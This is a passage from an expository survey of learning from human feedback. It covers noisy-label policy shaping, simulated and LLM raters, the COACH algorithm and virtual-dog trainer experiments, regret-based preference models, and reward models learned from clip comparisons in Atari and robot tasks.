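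In a continuous world the agent almost never visits the same state twice, so the counts stay close to zero. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts how likely each action is to be good in a given state. Labels then carry over to similar states, as in TAMER.

The network's training still takes C into account. If it predicts that an action is good with probability y, the chance of hearing "right" is

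yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

At C = 0.75 and y = 0.9, this is 0.70. The network therefore accounts for some "wrong" labels even for good actions, and a single one changes its prediction little. Several output branches share most of the network, which better shows where the predictions are uncertain. The agent multiplies the predictions by its own policy, as in Advise, and gives them less weight over time.

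Wei and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint robot arm, again with a program as the teacher. The program approved every action whose value was within 2.5% of the best, which avoids the narrowness that Cederborg and colleagues had found. With correct labels and the best settings, the method clearly beat learning alone and did slightly but not significantly better than a version of TAMER. With 75% correct labels, its lead over TAMER was about 14%, but the overall comparison of the three methods just missed significance. With 60% correct labels, it showed no reliable benefit. The network removed the need for recurring states, but the experiment doesn't show whether it can learn from the labels people actually give.

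### How simulated teachers spread

Simulated teachers became a standard research tool because they are fast, cheap and repeatable. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, tried to make them behave more like people. Their program compares two clips of a simulated robot using the task's true score, and researchers can give it one of several weaknesses. It can choose at random more often when the scores are close, pick the wrong clip 10% of the time, give more weight to the end of a clip, call two clips equal or skip a comparison. Leading methods learned well from correct answers but often did badly when some answers were wrong. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses adapted versions of these teachers.

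Such programs are still more consistent than people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate robot clips. The participants used between 4 and 12 grades and often gave different grades to clips with similar scores. The paper's method still learned almost as well from their ratings as from simulated ones.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a simulated teacher with people on seven sets of robot data. The average scores were similar, at 78.6 with the simulated teacher and 75.5 with people. Scores were practically equal on five of the sets, but on one of the two walking tasks the score was 108.1 with the simulated teacher and 90.8 with people.

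These comparisons favour the simulated teacher because its answers and the final score come from the same formula. If people prefer a more natural way of walking, for instance, an agent that learns to walk that way may lose points. A method can also look good in simulation without researchers ever testing it on people. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

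### Language models as stand-in raters

A language model can judge tasks for which nobody has written a scoring rule. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024) used one as the teacher in a small gridworld where an agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door. They combined its advice with the agent's own policy, giving the advice less weight when the model was uncertain. But they had first trained the model, BERT, on the choices of a program that assumed each state had one correct action. Their teacher therefore partly copied the older kind of simulated teacher, and could inherit the same assumption.

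More often, language models now judge other models' answers, either to evaluate them or to produce training data. How closely their judgments match people's depends heavily on the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where raters decided whether an answer broke a specific written rule, the AI judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap on subjective questions. In one part of the study, five AI judges and three people scored the same answers in eight Indian languages. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

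| Criterion | Between people | Between AI judges | AI judges with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On the last two criteria, the AI judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Anyone who saw only the agreement among the AI judges would have overestimated their reliability. The five judges included GPT-4 and Grok 4, and newer models may do better.

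The overview in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that well-instructed AI judges match or exceed the level of agreement among people even on subjective questions. Part of the conflict comes from how researchers measure agreement. The average of several people's opinions is steadier than one person's, so it is easier to match. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of three people on the checkable criterion, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.52, which made the judges appear better than people.

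That can't be the whole explanation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which studied argument quality, an AI judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56% of the time. This comparison is uneven in the same way, but the judge also did well in a fairer test against individuals whose own votes were left out of the group. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge followed the group's average opinion more closely than 29 of 36 individuals did. AI judges can evidently predict typical opinion well on some subjective tasks, though how well probably depends on the language and subject.

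The GPT-5 judge was worth about two human raters, and averaging several AI judges added little. Advise assumes that errors in feedback are independent, and averaging helps less when they aren't. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time. Language models learn from similar text in similar ways, so they are likely to share errors. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, combining judges brought the result closer to the judges' shared view but not to people's.

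Some of the errors are well known. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models trained on poorly specified preferences can rely on superficial features such as formatting. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists LLM judges' tendencies to favour an answer because of its position or because they wrote it. A judge can also score consistently and still agree poorly with people.

Making a simulated rater more accurate doesn't always make it more realistic. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), training on human preferences eventually made a language model worse even as its measured reward rose. Preferences from GPT-4 alone didn't reproduce this failure. The simulation reproduced it only after the researchers varied the simulated raters and added random errors.

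Language models also play the user in tests of AI assistants, and the choice of model can greatly affect the result. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tested an assistant in a simulated kitchen and changed only the model playing the user. The share of tasks finished in time ranged from 2.2% with a small Qwen model to 28.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One remedy is to collect a small number of human labels alongside many cheap AI ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the difference between human and AI preferences as a bias to estimate, because more AI labels would only give a more precise measure of the AI's preferences. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, AI labelling under human guidance reached higher agreement than either people or AI alone. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that AI-generated preferences perform about as well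 as human ones in academic work, but leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

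## A virtual dog in a gridworld: feedback that depends on what the learner already does

A simulated teacher that checks each move against a known good policy judges the same move the same way throughout training, but a person might judge it differently after watching the learner improve. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people do this using a virtual dog, and based a learning algorithm, COACH, on the result.

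### The same step, praised and punished

The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train the dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green. An alright dog avoided it but took a detour, first left and then up. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green. After every step, participants gave feedback by moving a slider with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to treats. The researchers scored the slider's position from −50 to 50.

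The slider had no effect on the dog, because the researchers had fixed all its steps in advance. The dog walked to the goal three times. Its behaviour on the first two walks depended on the participant's group, but on the third every participant saw the "alright" behaviour, so they all judged the same first step, the start of the detour.

| Dog on the first two walks | Change on the third walk | Mean score | Median score |
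|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Better | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | None | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the dog behave badly tended to praise the step, while people in the other two groups tended to punish it. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the others, so the sign of the feedback depended on what the learner had done before.

The result only partly fits the theory that grew out of it. The "alright" group gave the lowest scores, though not significantly lower than those of the "good" group. If people had scored only the change from the dog's usual behaviour, the "alright" group should have averaged about 0, and the "good" group should have given the lowest scores because its dog had got worse. Perhaps people were also comparing the step with the best route, or had lost patience with a dog that took the same detour a third time.

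MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part, but their means, spreads and test statistics imply roughly 15 to 20 per group. That was enough to show a change of sign in the feedback, but even the praise in the "bad" group was only just significant on a one-sided test.

### Why a fixed target causes trouble

TAMER treats each keypress as a sample of a fixed quantity, the reward that an action deserves. If trainers give less praise as the agent improves, the agent lowers its estimate of the reward for a good action.

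MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They trained a TAMER agent to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large total, and then trained it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it began to drive.

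Suppose the agent had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving (both numbers are invented). If the trainer praises staying with a reward of 1, that is lower than predicted, so the prediction for staying falls towards 1. Once it drops below 3, driving has the higher prediction, so the praise for staying has caused the agent to drive instead.

Other algorithms fail in different ways. Q-learning adds up praise over time, so it may settle into a loop of actions that earns net positive feedback. Advise would treat early praise for a partly correct action as evidence against the best one, and one of its reviewers had raised a similar concern.

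### COACH: the trainer in place of the critic

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary actor-critic method adjusts a policy, called the actor, using a critic, which is a learned estimate of whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person.

The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, and π(s,a) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. A standard result called the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to change θ to raise the expected return:

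direction = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction in θ that most increases the probability of action a. The formula pushes each action's probability up in proportion to its value.

Subtracting V(s) from every action value in a state doesn't change this direction. The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so changes in them add up to 0, and V(s) times 0 is 0. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), can therefore replace Q(s,a).

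The agent doesn't have to work through every state and action. Simply by acting, it samples states and actions in roughly the right proportions. It does sample its favourite actions more often, so the update after a single action divides by the probability of that action:

change in θ = α × [∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)] × A(s,a)

The step size, α, is a small positive number. The agent doesn't know A(s,a), so COACH uses the trainer's feedback, f, in its place:

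change in θ = α × [∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)] × f

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates move the policy towards a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain the consequences using a state with three actions. With invented values of 0, 5 and 10 for the worst, middle and best actions, the advantages are:

| What the learner usually does | V | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
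|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Chooses at random | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action earns +5 when the learner already takes the worst action and −5 when it already takes the best, even though the action's value is the same in both cases.

Suppose the learner chooses at random, happens to take the best action and receives +5. Its policy has one preference number per action, all starting at 0, and converts them into probabilities. With α = 0.05, the preference for the best action rises by 0.05 × 5 × ⅔, or about 0.17, and the other two fall by about 0.08 each. The probability of the best action rises from 33% to 39%. V also rises, from 5 to about 5.4, so the next time the learner takes the best action, its advantage is about 4.6.

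Feedback of this kind matches how professional animal trainers learn to give it. They praise an action less as it becomes routine, respond more strongly to bigger improvements, and reward a partly correct action only until the learner can do better. COACH can also handle fading praise, because even weak praise makes an action more likely and silence leaves its probability unchanged. Under COACH, the single reward that made the TAMER robot drive off would have made it more likely to stay.

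### Tests with simulated feedback and a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared three algorithms in an 8-by-5 gridworld with a row of cells to avoid between the start and the goal. A program gave feedback in one of three styles. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback style 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: +5 at the goal, −1 in cells to avoid | Learned the task | Sometimes failed | Poor, but reasonable once feedback also reached earlier moves |
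| Action: as above, plus 1 for each correct move | Went round in circuits | Slightly the best | Good |
| Improvement: the exact advantage | Slow; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback its designers had assumed, so the choice between them depends on how people give feedback. The "improvement" teacher was also unrealistically good, since it had access to the learner's policy and could calculate the advantage exactly, while a human trainer has to guess the policy by watching.

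For the robot test, one co-author trained the TurtleBot with a games controller that sent −1, +1 or +4. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, using features the team had designed for the colours of the ball and the cylinder. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following the ball, but failed at the two that combined lessons. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and pressed +4 to reinforce everything it had just done.

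That comparison mixes two differences between the algorithms. Under COACH, the credit from a +4 reached far back, falling by half only for actions almost four minutes earlier, whereas TAMER credited only actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier. TAMER's failure with the lure therefore shows that it couldn't reward a long sequence, and has little to do with whether feedback depends on the policy. The forgetting is better evidence for the team's theory, but the trainer knew the theory and deliberately let praise fade.

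### When the algorithms converge

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) finds that the original COACH has a narrower guarantee than its name suggests. If the trainer gives ordinary one-step rewards as feedback, COACH behaves as though the discount factor γ were 1, whatever its real value in the task. Suppose one route gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while another gives 10 immediately. The first route is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only when γ is above 0.6, but COACH chooses it for any γ.

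Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. Shah and colleagues prove that E-COACH converges when the feedback consists of one-step rewards, labels that mark each action as correct (1) or not (0), or advantages. The drawback is that later feedback counts for less. At γ = 0.9, feedback given 20 steps into an episode has about an eighth of its original weight. By their analysis, TAMER works with correctness labels but not one-step rewards, because it doesn't look ahead, while Q-learning works with both. Whether either algorithm works with advantages remained open.

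The claim about labels seems to contradict the earlier gridworld test, where Q-learning went round in circuits when it received a point for each correct move. The proof assumes that a learner who always acts correctly receives 1 at every step forever, so any wrong move loses a point that the learner can't get back. But if reaching the goal ends the feedback, a circuit with a positive total can still yield more reward than reaching the goal. The guarantee is therefore more secure for continuing tasks than for episodic ones. Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback in Shah and colleagues' own 10-by-10 grid, so other settings probably matter too.

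### Reward as a message

People may make their praise depend on a learner's progress because they use it to tell the learner something rather than to reinforce its behavior. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compared these two accounts in two experiments, also with a virtual dog. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reported the same two experiments and added several more. Ho and Littman also co-wrote the COACH paper.

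The grid had nine cells. The dog started at the bottom left and had to follow a path up and then right to a house at the top right, staying out of a garden that filled the other four cells. In the first experiment, 39 people each judged all 24 possible moves, shown in isolation. The researchers then looked for positive circuits, which are loops that gave the dog more reward than going home. People who meant their rewards as incentives should have avoided creating these loops.

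Ho and colleagues asked participants what a dog would put up with for a given amount of praise. Judged by those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop of moves that the dog would find worthwhile. In one six-move loop, the dog walks most of the way to the house, cuts back through the garden and returns to the start. A teacher who praises correct moves and punishes incorrect ones would praise four of these moves and punish two. On a scale from −1 to +1 per move, participants gave the loop an average total of +1.20.

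The feedback didn't always follow the communication account either. Fifteen people marked moves as correct or incorrect, roughly as the researchers had expected, but another 16 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. They may have been teaching "stay on the path" first, or expecting the dog to recognise path cells as a type. Feedback like that gives a learner little reason to go to the house, however short-sighted the learner is.

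The scale mixed shocks and biscuits with scolding and praise, so a follow-up gave each of 80 people a scale with either only physical or only verbal labels. The results hardly differed, with 36 of 40 people creating circuits on the physical scale and 35 of 40 on the verbal one.

In the next experiments, one dog improved according to a fixed script. After two perfect days, participants still gave the six-move loop a positive total, averaging +0.67. When a different group saw seven perfect days, the average total was no longer distinguishable from zero, but the correct moves within the loop still earned about 0.4 each. This fading only partly matches COACH's assumption that feedback reflects advantage, since a perfect learner's best move has an advantage of exactly 0. In the first of these experiments, participants' ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of about 0.95 with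 its true ability, which suggests that trainers can estimate a learner's policy well enough, at least in a nine-cell grid.

The last set of experiments used dogs that really learned. In each of three versions, 180 people trained one of six algorithms for ten short "days". Four of the algorithms tried to maximise the feedback, and two treated it as evidence about which policy the teacher wanted. Participants taught nearly all the algorithms to stay on the path, but they taught the whole task far more reliably to the two that treated feedback as evidence. The other four tended to collect praise along the path without entering the house. A version without random exploration and one with a virtual child in place of the dog gave broadly similar results.

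The reward-maximising learners could be taught. In simulations, all six algorithms learned the task from a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house and punished stepping into the garden or walking backwards, but people didn't teach that way.

The small grid made the evidence-based learners easy to build. One of them started by assigning equal probability to each of the 2,592 possible policies. A 5-by-5 grid of the same kind has about 1.1 trillion policies, so a learner would need a shortcut, such as treating each cell separately.

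### Were people reinforcing a short-sighted dog?

The most serious rival explanation is that people did mean to reinforce the dog, but assumed it cared only about the next reward. Such a dog would learn from a reward for each correct step, so the two accounts predict the same feedback. Ho and colleagues pointed out that the predictions differ only if the learner values future rewards enough.

As evidence, the paper reports that 35 of the 39 participants thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. But people may well believe that a dog would prefer this sequence and still doubt that it could plan six moves ahead to get it.

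The experiments with real learners are harder to dismiss, because participants could watch the dog collect praise and avoid the house. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people reduced rewards for correct moves when the learner exploited those rewards, and learners that planned ahead received slightly more. But that analysis covered only correct moves, and trainers could also have responded by punishing backward moves harder. Most of Knox and Stone's trainers in the 30-state gridworld gave more punishment than praise when the agent was very far-sighted, though the punishment was rarely sufficient. The combined evidence is strong that people don't naturally design incentives for a far-sighted learner, but weaker on whether they intend their feedback as communication.

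Research on punishment between people gives the communication account some support. Mott and Solomon (2025) studied punishments aimed at an action and punishments aimed at a person. When recipients mistook one kind for the other, participants based their predictions of the recipients' future behaviour on what the recipients believed, not on what had actually happened. If people thought of punishment purely as an unpleasant consequence, the recipient's interpretation should have made little difference. However, the study measured ordinary people's theories of punishment, not how well punishment works.

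### Deep COACH in Minecraft

The TurtleBot had relied on features designed for its task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network that took screen images as input from Minecraft, a game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right in a 10-by-10 room with a gold block in the middle. One task was to reach the block, and the other was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room.

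As with Deep TAMER, the trainer's feedback updated only a small network on top of a frozen encoder, which had learned from 10,000 images of random movement around the room. When the trainer gave feedback, the program stored it with up to ten preceding steps and reused these short histories many times. Because older histories came from older policies, the update adjusted for how likely the current policy was to take the same actions.

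The team also wanted trainers to see their feedback working. The agent always took its most probable action, rather than sampling randomly as in the theory, because erratic behaviour is hard to judge. A further term in the update kept the probabilities close together, so that a few keypresses could change which action was most probable.

Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. The original COACH, which applied a weighted sum to the encoder's output, failed to generalise. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour visibly changed. In the patrol task it often stopped, and in some trials it forgot what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH had lapses too, but nearly always corrected itself.

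Two of the co-authors did all the training, after a long and informal search for good settings, so the experiment doesn't show how other people would fare. Arumugam and colleagues said so and left tests with inexperienced trainers to later work. They took the decline in feedback over each session as a sign that feedback depended on the policy. Tired trainers would produce the same decline, as MacGlashan and colleagues had acknowledged, so the change of sign in the dog experiment is better evidence. Most early feedback in the block task was negative, whereas trainers in Tetris and Sophie's Kitchen gave generous praise. This fits a learner that starts badly, but it may also reflect the trainers' knowledge of how the algorithm worked.

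A single room with three actions is still a toy domain, even when the agent receives it as 84-by-84-pixel images. The encoder was trained on images of the same room, and the trainer could tell within seconds whether the agent was heading the right way.

### Regret: comparing an action with the best one

COACH measures an action against what the learner usually does. Knox and colleagues have worked with a different baseline, the best action available. In 2022 they compared two models of how people choose between clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. The regret model assumes that they prefer the clip whose actions fall less far short of the best ones:

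regret of a clip = sum over its steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s,a)]

The asterisks mean that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Each term is the optimal advantage, A*(s,a), with its sign reversed.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows three steps towards the goal and another shows three steps away from it, and neither reaches it. Both total −3, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 6, because each step away from the goal wastes one move and requires another to undo it. Most people would surely prefer the first clip. When Knox and colleagues collected preferences from people in a gridworld, the regret model predicted them better than the usual model did.

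"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward. In the example, the algorithm would learn a score of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. These scores are optimal advantages, but the algorithm treats them as rewards. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will still behave well, because the scores already take the future into account.

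Knox and colleagues used this to explain why training chatbots one turn at a time can work. If raters judge by regret, a reward model's score for an answer already estimates the optimal advantage of giving that answer. The argument is by analogy, since they ran their experiments in gridworlds. It also requires raters to judge where an answer will lead a conversation, which is much harder than seeing whether an agent is walking towards a goal.

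The regret model can't explain the dog experiment, because the optimal advantage doesn't depend on what the learner already does. The detour was never the best route, yet people praised it when it improved on what the dog had been doing. The difference may be that the trainers knew the dog's history, whereas a rater looking at two clips may know nothing about how the agent usually behaves.

A direct comparison can also remove the effect of the learner's current behavior. In the three-action example, the middle action's advantage was +5 with one learner and −5 with another, but the best action's advantage was 5 higher in both cases. When two options start from the same state, V(s) is the same for both and cancels out of the difference. Two answers to the same prompt start from the same state, but two clips may not.

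A thumbs-up on a single answer has no such protection. People who are used to a better model may not approve of an answer that would once have impressed them, much as participants scolded a good dog for a detour they would have praised in a bad one. If so, ratings collected at different times would not be on the same scale, and a developer who pooled them could mistake rising expectations for worsening answers.

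## Atari: reward models learned from comparisons of short clips

Comparisons suit an agent that practises for longer than anyone could watch, because a rater can judge recordings afterwards and may need to see only a few. Researchers first tried comparisons in small simulated worlds between 2011 and 2014. In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons to train neural networks on Atari games, and its raters saw less than 1% of what the agents did.

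### Rankings in small worlds

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) wanted to program swarms of robots. A goal such as exploring an area together belongs to the whole swarm, so it is hard to write a reward for one robot, and a person can't demonstrate the task by taking one robot's place. But a person can often say which of two attempts went better. In their method, the robot makes an attempt, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program fits a scoring rule to the rankings. The program then searches for a policy that scores well, and the robot tries it.

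In the experiments, the "expert" was also a program. In a 4-by-4 gridworld, the method found the best behaviour after about 30 rankings. A rival method that ignored the rankings and tried behaviour unlike anything it had tried before needed only about 20. When Akrour and colleagues put a simulated robot in a maze, their method did best, reaching the target after 39 attempts on average. A search that used the rankings directly, without learning a scoring rule, needed 140, and the rival did even worse. The grid allowed so few distinct behaviours that an agent could find the right one by chance, which made feedback seem less useful than it was.

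*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent sets a drug dose to shrink a tumour without poisoning the patient. After about 15 rankings, the agent matched a method that started from an expert's demonstration. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) needed about 30 rankings for a gridworld of 25 states but only two for Cart-Pole, where the state varies continuously. They attributed this to their description of the grid, which recorded the time spent in each cell but not which cells were neighbours. As in the robot-sorting experiments, the number of states did not reliably predict how much feedback the agent needed.

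Ranking whole attempts takes time because the expert has to watch them to the end. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used pairs of short clips that began in the same state. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps, and a program again compared them. In Mountain Car, the agent learned as much from 50 carefully chosen pairs as from 500 random ones. Random pairs often showed two policies doing almost the same thing. In two of the other three tasks, choosing pairs carefully helped only slightly.

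Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built on this work and gave reasons why earlier methods had not scaled. Some assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. In others, such as COACH, the agent learned only during episodes in which a trainer gave feedback. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at about 15 steps per second, which is too long for a trainer to give feedback throughout.

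The remark about hand-coded features is a little unfair to *APRIL*, whose program built its own features by grouping the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters. It then described each attempt by the share of time spent in each cluster. But Akrour and colleagues had already acknowledged that the number of clusters could grow exponentially as the readings became more varied. Clustering was practical for a robot with eight infrared sensors but would have been unworkable for a screen with thousands of pixels.

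### From a choice between clips to a reward

In the 2017 method, three processes run at the same time. In one, the agent plays and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward model's predictions in place of the score. A second picks pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to human raters. A third fits the reward model to the raters' choices. The agent never has to wait for the raters, and the reward model keeps changing as the agent improves.

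Each clip lasts one to two seconds, which is 25 steps in Atari. The rater compares two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.

To learn from a choice, the program needs a rule connecting rewards to preferences. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players. Let R₁ be the total reward that the model predicts over the first clip and R₂ the total over the second. Then

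P(rater prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the model predicts a total reward of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the probability that the rater prefers the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 5 gives more than 0.99.

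Fitting the reward model means changing its weights to make the raters' actual choices more probable. The penalty for each choice is

penalty = −ln(probability the model gave to that choice)

The penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater picks the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater picks the second, which leads to a larger correction. The correction pushes the predicted reward up at every step of the chosen clip and down at every step of the other, all by the same amount. The rater doesn't say which of the 25 steps mattered, but over thousands of comparisons, events that appear more often in preferred clips, such as the ball passing the opponent's paddle in Pong, end up with a higher predicted reward than events that appear equally often in both. TAMER had to estimate which action a keypress referred to, whereas here the rater judges the whole clip and the model learns which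 steps matter from many comparisons.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The team therefore assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, so the 0.73 becomes 0.71. The correction matters most for pairs that look very unequal. With a difference of 10, a single wrong answer would add a penalty of about 10 under the plain formula but only about 3 with the correction, so it distorts the model less.

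The team trained a group of three reward models, called an ensemble, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their predictions after putting them on the same scale. They could also use the ensemble to choose clips, by drawing ten times as many pairs as they needed and sending the rater those on which the three models disagreed most. A similar approach had produced a tenfold saving in Mountain Car, but in the larger tasks choosing by disagreement sometimes led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) dropped the ensemble when they extended the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, because choosing by disagreement hadn't improved on random choice.

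### People against the simulated teacher

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the feedback, taking three to five seconds per comparison. For each task, the team also ran the method with a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, and trained another agent directly on the true score.

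With only 700 labels from the simulated teacher, agents on the robot tasks nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they slightly outperformed them. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient on most tasks. The exception was Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where human labels were clearly better. Raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was more useful than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright.

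For Atari, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips per game. Each clip was 25 steps long, so they saw 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the agent's 50 million. The reward model had to supply rewards for the rest. In the kitchen and Tetris experiments, by contrast, someone watched nearly everything the agent did.

Agents trained on the simulated teacher's labels came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, and did so more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert. In Breakout and Space Invaders they improved a good deal but never matched it. In most games, human labels worked as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suspected that this was due to ordinary mistakes, inconsistent judgements between contractors working on the same run, and labelling in bursts, which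 left some stretches of training with few labels.

Two games departed from this pattern. In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the same algorithm learning from the game's own score. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it can learn little from the score. Raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn from that progress too.

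Neither result is as general as it looks. Ibarz and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, a deep version of Q-learning called DQN. Using only labels from the simulated teacher, it scored up to 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 algorithm had scored 0 with such labels. Human labels had therefore helped in 2017 by making up for a weakness in that algorithm. In Q\*bert, agents that also had demonstrations did about as well with human labels as with simulated ones. The human labels missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the reward model trained on them agreed well with the game score over 1,000 steps.

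Every human result from 2017 also comes from a single run, while those from the simulated teacher average three runs for Atari and five for the robot tasks. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so a modest gap between people and the simulated teacher in any one game may be due to chance. The overall pattern across the fifteen tasks is more reliable than the result on any one of them.

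People had beaten the simulated teacher in Pac-Man because it recognised only one winning strategy. The Atari teacher was bound to be harder for people to beat because it used the game score, which increases with any strategy that earns points and was also how the researchers graded the agents.

The team also taught three behaviours for which no score existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg. An Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. These demonstrations are closer to the method's purpose, but they are the least certain evidence because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by watching videos.

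### Hiding the score and the end of the game

Atari games usually display the score on screen. If the reward model had learned to read it, the experiment would have shown little about learning from people. The team therefore covered the score in all seven games, along with the count of remaining enemies in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

The end of an episode is a less obvious clue. Suppose a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step whatever it does. It will learn to stay on its feet because falling stops the reward, even though it was never told that falling is bad. Christiano and colleagues removed this clue. The robots no longer started afresh after a fall, and the Atari agents got no signal when they lost a life or the game ended. The game still restarted, but to the agent it was one continuing task. The researchers replaced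 most of these endings with a penalty in the simulated teacher's score, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from the comparisons.

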